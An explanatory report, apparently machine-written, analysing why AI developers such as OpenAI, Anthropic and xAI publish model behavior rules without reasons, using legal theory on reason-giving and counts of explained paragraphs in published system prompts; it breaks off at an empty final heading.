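# Why AI developers might publish behavior rules but withhold their reasons

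## Behavior rules, stated reasons and the possible motives for silence

Companies that build AI models write rules for how those models should act, including what to refuse, whose instructions to follow, when to add a warning and how formal to sound. Some companies publish part of these rules. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a first version of its rules in 2024, and Anthropic publishes a similar document for its Claude models. Only some of the published rules come with an explanation. This matters because the rules affect hundreds of millions of people and settle questions on which those people disagree, such as how far a chatbot should go in political persuasion. A company could have several motives for leaving out an explanation, some more respectable than others, and readers can't tell from the omission alone which one applies.

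### One rule with and without its reason

The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how it intends its models to behave, contains a rule about text that users bring to the conversation. In paraphrase, the bare rule is:

> The model may translate, summarize, classify or reformat text that the user supplies, even if it would normally refuse to write such text.

OpenAI prints a reason beside it, which makes the fuller version:

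> The model may translate, summarize, classify or reformat text that the user supplies, even if it would normally refuse to write such text, because the user already has the text and reworking it adds very little risk.

A reader who has the fuller version can work out cases that the rule does not list. Suppose a user photographs a handwritten page about making a drug and asks for a typed copy. The model should type it, because the user already has the page. If one step is illegible and the user asks the model to fill it in, the model should decline, because the user does not have that step. OpenAI forbids the model to supply missing parts or to fetch disallowed text from a link or a title, and someone who knew only the reason could have worked out both limits.

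Stated reasons also let a reader criticize the choice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model is supposed to comply. A critic might answer that this transformation does add risk, because a sortable list of phone numbers is more useful to a scammer than the original file. She can make that objection because OpenAI published the premise she disputes. If OpenAI had published only the rule, she could say little more than that she dislikes it.

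Stated reasons also let a reader notice when a rule has outlived its purpose. The same edition of the Model Spec advised models to work through hard problems in the visible reply if they could not reason privately before answering. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that advice of this kind made up for the limited intelligence of earlier models, and that newer ones learn the habit in training. A reader who knew this could have expected the advice to be removed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", which probably included this advice.

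By contrast, the same document gives no reason for its rule that the model must respect creators and their intellectual property. Two examples show the model refusing to print a song's full lyrics and refusing to get around a newspaper's paywall. Without knowing why OpenAI adopted the rule, a reader can't tell whether the model may quote eight lines of the song or reproduce a book that has been out of print for forty years. If OpenAI wanted to stay out of court, the answers depend on copyright law. If it wanted to protect authors' incomes, reproducing the out-of-print book looks much less troubling.

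### Which documents, and for whom

A behavior rule is any written instruction or standard for how an AI model should act. These rules appear in two kinds of document, both of which people often confuse with a third.

A system prompt is a set of instructions to the model that the developer places before a user's message to steer the model in a particular product. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes one that gives Claude the current date at the start of every conversation and encourages habits such as putting code snippets in a standard format. Anthropic uses this prompt in its website and phone apps, but not for outside programmers who connect to the model directly. Some system prompts are more contentious. The public instructions for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to assume that media viewpoints "are biased", as PolitiFact reported in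 July 2025.

A model spec is a document setting out how a developer intends its models to behave. Alan Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes specs from system prompts by their content and readers. System prompts usually carry operational details, such as which tools the model can use, while specs usually address people, and the model may have no access to the spec when it answers. OpenAI's spec fits this description, since OpenAI names humans as the primary audience, including its own staff, users, researchers and policymakers. Anthropic's spec, which it calls a constitution, fits less neatly. When Anthropic released a new version in January 2026, it said that it had written the text primarily for Claude and uses it in training.

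A usage policy governs what customers may do with the product, so its provisions are not behavior rules. But a developer can choose which document should deal with a problem. OpenAI leaves much of spam and scamming to its usage policies, reasoning that the harm depends on how someone uses the text the model writes.

How much a missing reason reveals depends on the rule's intended reader. A system prompt is a working instruction that the model receives again in every conversation, so it is unsurprising when one is terse. A missing reason in OpenAI's Model Spec deserves more attention, because OpenAI commits itself there to openness about "the important rules and reasons" behind the behavior of ChatGPT and its other consumer products, though the word "important" lets it leave some out. An unexplained rule from Anthropic would fit poorly with the company's theory of training. Anthropic gave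 up an earlier list of standalone principles because it came to believe that models need to understand why a rule exists before they can apply it sensibly to new situations.

### The rule, the reason and the process

A developer can disclose a rule, the reason for it, or the process that produced it without disclosing the others. The creators' rights provision gives a rule without a reason. OpenAI does describe the process. It reports that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other departments give input before a broad group approves the result. This tells readers that lawyers were consulted, but not what they said about song lyrics.

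Process also includes how a company trains a model to follow its rules once they are written, and how it checks the results. Chan wants developers to publish more about this, but he concedes that training techniques bring a competitive advantage and that a list of the signals a company monitors could help attackers evade its filters. These arguments for withholding details of process don't necessarily apply to the reasons behind the rules. A company's need to keep secret how it generates training data, for example, doesn't explain why it says nothing about the purpose of its copyright rule.

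### Withholding and omission, motive and justification

A developer withholds a reason when it has one and decides to keep it private. If it publishes no reason because no one wrote one down, agreed on one or thought one worth adding, that is omission.

A large company can omit reasons without meaning to hide them. OpenAI describes much of the work on its Model Spec as translation, in which staff make existing work on safety and policy simpler and more accessible. Reasons can get lost in that process. Contributors can also agree on a rule but disagree about why. OpenAI says that real consensus is often possible, especially when people force themselves to write the tradeoffs down precisely. This implies that consensus sometimes fails, and suggests that disagreements can go unnoticed until someone writes the tradeoffs down.

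A developer's motive for silence, meaning what actually leads it to give no reason, is also distinct from the justification for that silence. In this report, silence is defensible if the developer could state its motive openly, silence actually serves the developer's purpose, and no lesser measure would serve that purpose equally well.

The first of those conditions ties the judgment to a motive, so it helps to consider the motives a company could have had for its silence as well as the one it did have. A company might leave a rule about biological weapons unexplained because the explanation would reveal an embarrassing failure in its testing. That is a poor motive, but a full explanation might also identify the hardest step in making the weapon, which would be a good reason to withhold it. An internal email revealing the poor motive would therefore not prove that the company should have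 published its explanation. The strong argument for secrecy would not prove that anyone at the company had it in mind, either. Another company might refuse to explain its rule on song lyrics because it sincerely fears helping wrongdoers. That is a good motive, but the silence achieves nothing if the explanation would be of no use to them.

### Seven candidate motives

1. Liability. A stated reason can become evidence against the company, for instance by showing that it knew of a danger before someone came to harm.
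2. Trade secrets. A full reason may draw on test results, usage data or training methods, which have commercial value because competitors do not know them.
3. Avoiding commitments. A reason reaches further than its rule. A company that defends its lyrics rule by pointing to authors' incomes will have to answer for everything else its model does to authors' incomes.
4. Avoiding political controversy. People who accept a rule may still quarrel over the reason for it, and a company that gives none can hope to keep them all as customers.
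5. Small readership. Staff may believe that hardly anyone reads the document and that explanations would take more work than they repay.
6. Fear of evasion. A reason points to the fact on which a rule turns, and a dishonest user then knows which fact to fake.
7. No settled reason. Staff may have inherited the rule, supported it on conflicting grounds, or simply picked one workable default among several.

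The first four motives and the fear of evasion lead a company to withhold its reasons, while small readership and the lack of a settled reason lead it to simply leave them out.

Several of these concerns appear in the developers' own writing. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec. It hides its models' private reasoning partly "for competitive reasons", and it points out that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information can itself contain that information. OpenAI also observes that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. It considers this a benefit, but it would be a drawback for a company that wanted more freedom to change its rules. Chan warns that if developers must show that their models comply, they may write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. These sources show that the concerns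 exist, but not that any of them led a company to leave a particular rule unexplained.

### Why silence alone cannot identify the motive

Each of the seven motives would produce the same thing, a rule with no reason beside it. Probability theory gives a compact way to put the difficulty. Let A and B be two rival motives and E a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

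The odds that a company is silent because it fears lawsuits, rather than because it has no settled reason, change with new evidence. The new odds equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the company fears lawsuits divided by its probability if the company has no settled reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that either kind of company would leave its copyright rule unexplained nine times in ten. The ratio is 1, so the silence doesn't change the odds. Now suppose the company deleted an explanation a month after a plaintiff quoted it in court. If a company afraid of lawsuits would do that three times in ten, and a company with no settled reason one time in thirty, the ratio is 9, and the odds in favor of fear of lawsuits become nine times higher.

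So evidence helps distinguish the motives where they would produce different patterns across rules, across audiences or over time. A company's own account of its motive is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company with an embarrassing motive would give the same explanation as one with a respectable motive. The table gives one pattern for each motive.

| Motive | Pattern that would set it apart |
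|---|---|
| Liability | The company removes or thins out explanations after plaintiffs use them, and keeps those that carry no legal risk. |
| Trade secrets | The company gives its reasons to regulators or large customers who promise confidentiality. |
| Avoiding commitments | Rules that the company regards as permanent have reasons; rules that it expects to change have none. |
| Avoiding political controversy | Reasons are missing on topics that divide voters, even where nobody could come to harm. |
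| Small readership | Reasons are missing about equally across subjects, and the company adds them when a document gains readers. |
| Fear of evasion | Reasons are missing where users would gain by getting around a rule, and the company also hides the exact point at which the model refuses. |
| No settled reason | Internal records contain no agreed reason, and staff give different answers to the same question. |

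A company that withholds its reason for a rule about suicide might fear either lawsuits or evasion. Whether it publishes the exact point of refusal is better evidence of which one it fears, because that point would help an evader at least as much as the reason would, while a company worried only about evidence of what it knew could publish it. Willingness to share reasons confidentially with a regulator helps to distinguish a company protecting trade secrets from one afraid of liability, because those reasons may still surface in court. The pattern for "no settled reason" is the hardest to check because outsiders seldom see internal records. A company may also have several motives, even for a single rule.

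The October 2025 Model Spec illustrates such comparisons. Its rule against political messages aimed at particular people or groups concerns a divisive topic, yet OpenAI explains that it wants to be cautious while its models grow more persuasive. A note beside one example also describes a way around the rule, which is to pretend to be the person one wants to manipulate. OpenAI would be unlikely to publish all this if it had a general policy of avoiding controversy or hiding anything useful to evaders. The copyright rule has no stated reason, which is consistent with a fear of lawsuits. But the rule that limits profanity to clearly appropriate contexts has no stated reason either, and the motives for withholding one seem far-fetched there, because swearing is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit and a user who wants it can simply ask. Omission is a good enough explanation for the profanity rule's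 missing reason, and it might explain the copyright rule's too.

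## Arguments about when reasons may be left unstated

Courts leave most of their decisions unexplained. In the term that began in October 2006, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It typically denies a petition in one sentence. A trial judge rules on an objection by saying "sustained" or "overruled", and juries give no reasons. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer collects these examples in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. He is one of several scholars who have asked when decisions may be left unexplained. Most of their arguments concern judges, but many also apply to companies that write behavior rules.

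### Why giving a reason creates a commitment

Schauer made his argument in "Giving Reasons", a 1995 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, and restated it in the later book. He starts by observing that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast.

The reason for a rule can apply more widely than the rule itself. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives because such laws restrict privacy. Many other laws also restrict privacy, and courts soon used the right to privacy to decide cases that had nothing to do with contraception. This matters for AI developers because a behavior rule already covers many conversations, and the reason for it may cover many other rules.

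Giving a reason also commits the speaker to other cases that the reason covers. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, and the friend asks her to support another charity that does the same. Schauer calls this kind of commitment "presumptive", meaning that she can refuse but now has to explain why, perhaps by pointing to a difference between the charities or saying she can't afford it. People who keep abandoning their own reasons also lose credibility. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to enforce property agreements that excluded buyers by race, on the ground that private discrimination becomes an act of the state once a court enforces it. That reason would also have covered many wills and trespass complaints, but the Court would not go that far, and the case became a standard example of a court not taking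 its own reason seriously.

Suppose a developer publishes the rule "do not give a view on abortion" and adds "because users disagree deeply". Users also disagree deeply about immigration, gun control and religion, so unless the developer can point to a difference, its model should not give a view on those subjects either. Anyone who catches the model endorsing stricter gun laws then has a complaint that the rule alone would not have supported. Users disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, too, and the developer presumably wants the model to answer that question. The reason also doesn't support the rule in every case. If a church runs the model for members who all share one view of abortion, there is no disagreement to justify the model's reticence. Publishing only the rule avoids these arguments, which appeals to a company that wants to avoid commitments.

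### The lock-in argument

Judges have the same worry about decisions they make in a hurry. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court let Idaho enforce most of its ban on certain medical treatments for transgender minors while a lawsuit over the ban continued. Three justices wrote separate opinions, but the Court as a whole did not issue one, as the law professor Steve Vladeck notes in *Bonus 76*.

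Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result and argued in his opinion that the Court should be careful about explaining such orders. It has to decide them quickly, without full briefing or oral argument, and a final ruling may be one to three years away or more. A written opinion on who is likely to win can create what Kavanaugh calls a "lock-in effect", in which lower courts treat the early assessment as settled and stop working through the question themselves. He conceded that an unexplained order has some of the same effect, and that the Court should sometimes explain itself anyway, as it did over pandemic vaccine mandates.

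Developers make hurried decisions too. A company that writes a rule in the week before a launch may have only a hunch about why the rule is right, and may not want to defend that hunch for years. But Kavanaugh's worry depends on lower courts having to follow the Supreme Court, and the only comparable thing a company has is perhaps its model. Because Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, a bad reason there could affect a great deal of Claude's behavior, whether or not outsiders could read it. That danger is a good argument for drafting reasons carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping them private.

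A company can also avoid much of the lock-in by marking a reason as provisional. Kavanaugh himself gave a short reason for an interim vote in August 2025, in a case brought by NetChoice, a trade group of internet companies. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Matters On The Shadow Docket?* (2025), he thought NetChoice would probably win the case but voted against temporary relief because the group had not shown that the balance of harms favored it. Readers could see that his vote was not a judgment on the merits. A developer could similarly write, "For now the model gives no view on abortion, because our tests for political balance are not yet reliable. We will review this in the spring." Some people will quote the reason and leave out "for now", but a company that later changes course can still point to its warning.

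That reason is also narrower than "users disagree deeply", since it applies only to topics on which the tests are unreliable. But a company can't narrow its reasons at will, because the reason it publishes has to be its real one. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) distinguishes two standards of candor. Judges must not knowingly say anything false or misleading under the narrow standard, and must also disclose the weak points in their reasoning under the broader one. A developer that gives no reason violates at most the broader standard, while one that invents a narrow reason to escape the implications of its real one violates both.

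The company could also keep the broad reason and state exceptions. "Because users disagree deeply and evidence cannot settle the matter" excludes vaccines. But evidence also cannot settle whether it is wrong to eat meat, so the amended reason implies something about how the company's model should discuss vegetarianism.

A ruling is harder to apply when its reasons are left unstated. *What Trial Judges Want* points out that trial judges who receive an explanation don't have to guess which arguments remain open, and can more easily tell when unusual facts call for an exception. Similarly, if a programmer building a debate-practice app on a model knows only that the model gives no view on abortion, she can't be sure whether it will write a one-sided speech on request.

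The lock-in argument supports delaying an explanation better than it supports never giving one. Kavanaugh defended silence early in a case, before the courts had fully considered it. A developer's rule never gets a final hearing, so a company that waits until it feels sure of its reasons can wait indefinitely.

### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reason

Sometimes a company has no single reason to give. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how people who disagree about fundamentals can still decide cases together. They agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people to show mutual respect. In his lectures *Political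 Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements also play a large role outside the law.

Three employees might support the rule on abortion for different reasons. Alice believes a machine should not influence people's moral convictions. Ben expects any answer to lose the company customers. Carla thinks the model's "view" is an accident of its training data and therefore worthless. If the company publishes Alice's reason, it misdescribes what Ben and Carla think and commits them to conclusions they reject. Carla, for example, might let the model give its view once training methods improve, which Alice would never allow.

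But disagreement among staff doesn't always justify withholding reasons. The people Sunstein describes do explain themselves, leaving out only the larger theory. Alice, Ben and Carla could probably all accept "people on either side of the abortion debate should feel able to use this product", and a company with a modest shared reason like that could publish it. Disagreement is a good excuse when staff can't agree even on a reason that modest. It is also a good excuse when the competing reasons would all lead to the same answer in any case likely to arise, because readers would gain little from seeing them.

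Publishing the competing reasons is better when they would lead to different answers in cases that will come up. Suppose a philosophy student asks the model to take a side so that she can practice arguing against it. Alice might allow this because the student wants an opponent, not moral guidance. Ben would worry about screenshots of the model's answer. Whoever applies the rule has to choose between these views, and users would benefit from knowing that the question is open. Courts routinely publish such disagreements. An American justice who accepts the outcome of a case but rejects the reasoning can write an opinion "concurring in the judgment", and in Britain each judge traditionally gave a separate opinion. Schauer notes that the British practice makes it harder for lawyers to work out what the majority agreed on. A company could state each view in a sentence.

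The company might still hesitate because Ben's sentence would look bad, but then it would be withholding a reason. Sunstein's argument applies to people who can't agree on a reason, so it doesn't justify withholding one out of embarrassment.

People can also agree on an abstraction without agreeing on what it requires. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives freedom of speech as an example. OpenAI's unexplained rule on creators' rights may involve both kinds of agreement. Almost anyone can accept the phrase about respecting creators, and OpenAI's staff evidently agreed on what the model should do about song lyrics and paywalls. But OpenAI gives readers nothing that connects the phrase to the examples.

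### Acoustic separation and the fear of evasion

The best argument for hiding a reason from people who would exploit it comes from criminal law. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public ("do not steal"), from decision rules, which guide officials ("punish whoever steals"). He then imagines a society with what he calls acoustic separation, in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only the rules meant for it.

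His main example is duress, the defense that someone committed a crime under threat. It seems unfair to punish a person for giving in to pressure that the judge might not have resisted either. But if everyone knows about the defense, some people may give in too easily. In the imaginary society this conflict disappears, because the public hears only that the crime is forbidden, while judges hear that they should excuse anyone who acted under duress.

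Real societies have no soundproof rooms, but Dan-Cohen argues that the law comes closer to this arrangement than one might expect, because some messages are more likely to reach officials than the public. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how a judge could announce in plain words that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical language that only lawyers understand.

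An AI developer might tell the public that its model refuses to help with weapons, while giving the model more detailed instructions for distinguishing dangerous requests from innocent ones. Explaining those instructions could show dishonest users which facts to fake. The developer might then make the model refuse everyone, including a toxicologist with a legitimate question. If withholding the explanation keeps the instructions effective, it benefits honest users as well as the company.

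This argument applies to relatively few rules. Someone has to gain by getting around the rule, and the reason has to reveal something about how the developer recognizes a bad request that isn't already obvious. Rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud can meet these conditions. Rules about tone and formatting don't, and neither does the rule on abortion, because a user who gets around it obtains only an opinion. Even for weapons, the argument covers only the revealing part of the reason. "Because these weapons could kill thousands of people" doesn't help an attacker, so the developer can publish that and withhold the technical detail it considers most dangerous.

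The separation may also be hard to maintain. Dan-Cohen wonders in a footnote whether the public could guess the decision rules from patterns of outcomes. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a court, because a chatbot makes far more decisions and the model that applies the hidden rules is constantly talking with the public.

Dan-Cohen's example is also unusually favorable to secrecy, because the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one. He observes that no one is likely to complain about being spared punishment. A developer's hidden rule might instead be harsher than its public one. If the company suspended accounts on grounds it had never announced, for instance, users would have a legitimate complaint. Dan-Cohen does not endorse selective transmission even in criminal law, and writes that identifying examples of it may serve as much to warn as to approve.

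### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a much older test for whether secrecy is acceptable. He argued in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them, which he called a "maxim", is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one because the small one breaks up its territory. If the large state announced its principle, the smaller states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust.

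The test has well-known difficulties, many of which David Luban discusses in *The Publicity Principle* (2012). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), which draws on Luban, gives the example of a police raid on the mafia. If the police announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, but that hardly makes the raid unjust. The police could openly defend the more general principle that they sometimes arrive without warning. So the result depends on how generally the principle is stated, and Kant does not say how general it should be. Luban suggests that when publicity would defeat a plan, this is a sign of injustice only if the people who would thwart it have at least partly morally justifiable grounds. The small states have good grounds for resisting, unlike the mafiosi.

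The result of the test depends on the company's motive. A company could announce, "We leave out details that would help someone build a weapon," and only people who wanted those details would have cause to resist. It could not comfortably announce, "We leave out this reason because it would show that we knew our product was dangerous," because injured users would start looking for its internal records, with good reason. "We leave out this reason because it would annoy half our customers" is harder to judge. Customers would become suspicious, but whether their suspicion was justified would depend on the reason withheld. It would be justified if the company had secretly taken a side in a political dispute.

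A motive can pass this test and still be a poor justification, because Kant meant the test only to rule principles out. Powerful actors can also pass it too easily. In one of Kant's examples, a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will put rebels to death, because the announcement would not frustrate his purpose. Similarly, a company whose customers have no alternative could announce that it gives no reasons because nobody can force it to.

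Writers disagree about whether secrecy needs a public justification at all. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could make some otherwise wrong actions right, and that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret. *Secret Government* describes an opposing view that public officials may never hide the reasons for their policies. American freedom-of-information practice lies in between. An agency may give what lawyers call a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists, when answering would itself reveal what the agency is protecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason to reject this in principle, as long as the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. A developer could similarly publish its grounds for withholding reasons without always revealing which one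 applies.

### A test of defensibility

Courts also have more practical grounds for silence. Cohen (2015), in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons*, argues that giving reasons often conflicts with guidance, sincerity and efficiency, and that judges have to balance these values against the benefits of an explanation. Developers could face each of these conflicts. A long explanation may obscure a simple instruction. A team like Alice, Ben and Carla may be unable to write a joint explanation that they all believe. Writing explanations also takes time, which matters more if hardly anyone reads them. But a company that appeals to one of these values has to show that silence promotes it. One extra sentence beside a rule is unlikely to confuse anyone, and takes little time to write if staff have already agreed on it.

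Taken together, these arguments support the three conditions for defensible silence and show how to apply them.

1. Could the company state its motive openly? This is Kant's test, with Luban's correction, and one can try it on each candidate motive.
2. Does silence serve that motive? Fear of evasion fails here if users can easily discover the hidden information by using the product, or if the reason would not have helped them anyway.
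3. Would a lesser measure serve it as well? The company might give a provisional or narrower reason, state exceptions, publish competing reasons, or print the general purpose and omit the dangerous detail.

An AI developer could also explain its reasons in confidence to an internal reviewer or a regulator, without revealing them to potential wrongdoers. Deeks (2019) argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that when a government cannot reveal its reasons publicly, writing them down in secret still improves its decisions and imposes some checks on the people who make them.

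On the third question, a lesser measure should count if it works about as well as silence, because silence will nearly always protect a company slightly better than a partial explanation does. For example, a company might want to stay free to change its rule on abortion. It could say so openly, and silence does help it, but giving a reason marked "for now" would preserve most of the same freedom, so its silence is hard to defend on that ground.

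Private companies differ from courts in ways that make it easier to justify withholding their reasons. Courts can imprison people, and litigants need to know a court's reasons in order to appeal, whereas most chatbot users can switch to another chatbot. US judges also don't have to worry about being sued over the reasoning in their opinions or about competitors copying it. We can therefore learn little about liability and trade secrets from the arguments about judges, and those concerns need evidence of their own.

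In other respects, a company's silence is harder to excuse than a court's. An unexplained court order comes from a system that also provides reasoned opinions, published dissents and appeals, while a user who objects to a behavior rule may have nobody to appeal to. OpenAI has also voluntarily accepted some of the duty to give reasons by committing to openness in its Model Spec.

None of this shows why a particular company gave no reason. Supreme Court justices sometimes concur in a decision without explaining their separate position in writing, and for a long time scholars made little progress in understanding why. *Silent Concurrences* investigated this using private papers from the Burger Court of 1969 to 1986. The published decisions recorded only that these justices concurred, but the papers showed that some had run out of time or thought the case unimportant. Others had switched their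 votes reluctantly, were unsure of the right legal rule, or wanted to vote consistently without supporting a precedent they disliked.

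## What developers publish and what they say about it

Outsiders can rarely read an AI company's internal documents, but they can check which published rules come with reasons and read what the company's staff say about publishing them.

### Who publishes what

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine leading AI companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, looks at whether each company publishes its system prompts and whether it publishes a model spec.

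| Company | System prompts | Model spec |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for its website and phone apps | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Promised |
| Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No | No |

Six of the nine companies published neither document, so they had no public rules of this kind to explain. Meta has promised a spec that will cover subjects including its models' honesty, refusals and acceptance of being shut down. The Institute's summary of that promise does not mention reasons. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* discusses how one of its later models behaves, which is different from setting out rules for it.

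Even the companies with a "yes" in the table leave things out. Anthropic omits the part of its prompts that describes Claude's tools. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2026) notes that the company also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or for Claude Cowork, which does office work. As of June 2026, xAI hadn't updated its public collection of prompts since December 2025. That may be why Willison wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts for its chat products.

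The Future of Life Institute considers a company fully transparent about its prompts only if it explains how and why it made its key design decisions. The Institute's entries for Anthropic and xAI record what they published and how often they updated it, but no such explanations. The Institute asks for less from model specs. It wants them to be specific, cover many situations, include examples and have a dated history, and it wants evidence that the models comply. A company could apparently do all this without explaining its rules.

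The grades are even less informative about whether developers give reasons for their rules. The Institute's reviewers gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same B- for information sharing, although OpenAI publishes a detailed spec and Google DeepMind publishes neither document. The grade also covers eight other indicators, including incident reporting and lobbying on AI regulation, so finding out how often companies explain their rules requires reading the rules themselves.

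### Counting the reasons in two companies' prompts

An instruction could count as explained if it includes any purpose or cause for what it requires. This test is generous, because a long paragraph with six rules and one reason would pass.

In May 2025, xAI published the prompts for several Grok products. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces them in English with a Chinese translation. The prompt for the bot that answers questions on the social network X contains ten instructions. Seven concern language and format, such as replying in the language of the question, avoiding special formatting and staying within 750 characters. The other three concern what Grok should believe. xAI tells it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, to treat search results as a first pass, and to admit when it is unsure.

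None of the ten has a clear reason, though two are borderline. xAI tells Grok to use several paragraphs "to separate different ideas or points", which might count as a purpose. It also says that the search results are not Grok's beliefs, which might count as a reason for treating them as provisional.

xAI wasn't always this terse. Its prompt for DeepSearch, a research feature, tells Grok to write a self-contained answer because the user will not see its working. The same prompt asks for hedged language on most questions, to keep the answer approachable and open-ended, "especially on sensitive or debated topics". So xAI explained how to handle controversy in one product, and in another gave no reason for its most controversial instruction. A copy of the Grok 4 prompt that Willison posted in July 2025 under his username, simonw (2025), is mostly unexplained too. xAI gives no reason there for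 using tables in comparisons, or for letting Grok make politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated.

Anthropic explains more. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page from its Indonesian documentation, contains the English prompt dated November 9, 2026. Four parts of the prompt are ordinary paragraphs that are easy to compare.

| Part of the prompt | Paragraphs | Paragraphs with a reason |
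|---|---|---|
| Tone and formatting | 11 | 4 |
| Political even-handedness | 9 | 2 |
| Mental health and wellbeing | 13 | 5 |
| Refusals, apart from child safety | 8 | 2 |

Many of the reasons are only a few words long. For instance, Claude should not quote users' messages back to them because this can seem rude. It can decline to share opinions on contested political topics "to avoid influencing people", or because sharing them seems inappropriate, as it might for anyone in a professional setting. Claude should ignore the stated purpose of a request for a weapon design because the design is the same whether the user calls it defensive, commercial or fictional.

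Another reader might count a few paragraphs differently. For example, Anthropic tells Claude to mention support at the end of a factual answer about suicide "out of an abundance of caution". That phrase is not counted as a reason in the table because it could be attached to almost any rule.

Of the 41 paragraphs, 13 (about 32%) include a reason. If Anthropic had spread its reasons evenly, the four parts would contain about 3.5, 2.9, 4.1 and 2.5 of them, and the actual numbers are all within one of those figures. The political rules have proportionally fewer reasons than the formatting rules, but the difference could easily be chance. Randomly assigning the six reasons in those two parts to their twenty paragraphs would give the political paragraphs two or fewer about 43% of the time.

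### Testing for selective silence

These counts help show whether a company withholds reasons selectively or omits them for lack of time or interest. A company that withholds selectively should explain harmless rules, such as those on formatting, more often than sensitive ones, such as those on politics. If it only lacks time or interest, it should explain both about equally often.

Some invented rates show how much the Claude prompt tells us. Suppose that under omission the company explains 30% of its paragraphs on every subject. Under selective withholding, it still explains 30% of the harmless ones but only 10% of those on a sensitive subject. If that subject has *n* paragraphs, of which *k* include a reason, then

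$$\frac{P(\text{counts} \mid \text{omission})}{P(\text{counts} \mid \text{selective withholding})} = \left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{n-k}$$

Each explained paragraph makes omission three times as likely relative to selective withholding, and each unexplained one makes it slightly less likely. Of the 9 political paragraphs, 2 are explained, which gives a ratio of about 1.5 and is hardly any evidence for omission. The ratio is 2 for the refusal paragraphs and about 33 for the mental health paragraphs, where 5 of 13 are explained.

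This last result bears on liability, because people have brought wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google over chatbots and suicide. A company worried about creating evidence would have good reason to keep its explanations on this subject short. Anthropic tells Claude to put the wellbeing of a person in crisis ahead of the task because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". A plaintiff's lawyer could quote that explanation to show that Anthropic knew of the danger. If fear of lawsuits controlled what Anthropic explained, it probably would not have published it.

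The figure of 33 depends heavily on the assumed rates. If selective withholding reduced the share of explained paragraphs to 20% instead of 10%, the ratio would be only 2.6. The formula also treats the paragraphs as independent, although one conscientious employee may have written several of them. The evidence therefore favors omission over a policy of withholding reasons about mental health, but probably by less than a factor of 33.

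The Grok bot's prompt needs a different comparison because it contains no clear reasons. Suppose a company that writes terse prompts explains 5% of its formatting rules, while one that withholds only sensitive reasons explains 30% of them. The chance of finding no reason in seven formatting rules is then about 70% for the terse company and 8% for the selective one, a ratio of about 8.5 in favor of general terseness. But the instruction about using several paragraphs might count as explained. If it does, the ratio falls to about 1, and the prompt provides almost no evidence for either explanation.

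xAI could also be terse and secretive. A company that explains almost nothing can have a particular motive for one of its silences without leaving any sign of it in the pattern. The unexplained formatting rules show that xAI didn't need a special motive to leave out a reason. They can't show that it had none when it told Grok to be extremely skeptical.

Another weakness of counting is that it detects only whether a reason is present. A company could publish a respectable reason and withhold an embarrassing one. For example, "to avoid influencing people" is a good reason for a chatbot to keep its political opinions private, but fear of losing customers would lead to the same rule. If Anthropic had both reasons and published only one, the count would be the same as if it had only that one.

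In the child-safety part of the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to define the coded terms that people use to trade abuse material, and explains that knowing the terms helps someone gain access. The public learns the reason for the rule without learning the terms. When a company can explain a rule this way without helping wrongdoers, complete silence is hard to defend, even if the company sincerely fears evasion.

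### How much of the silence belongs to the document

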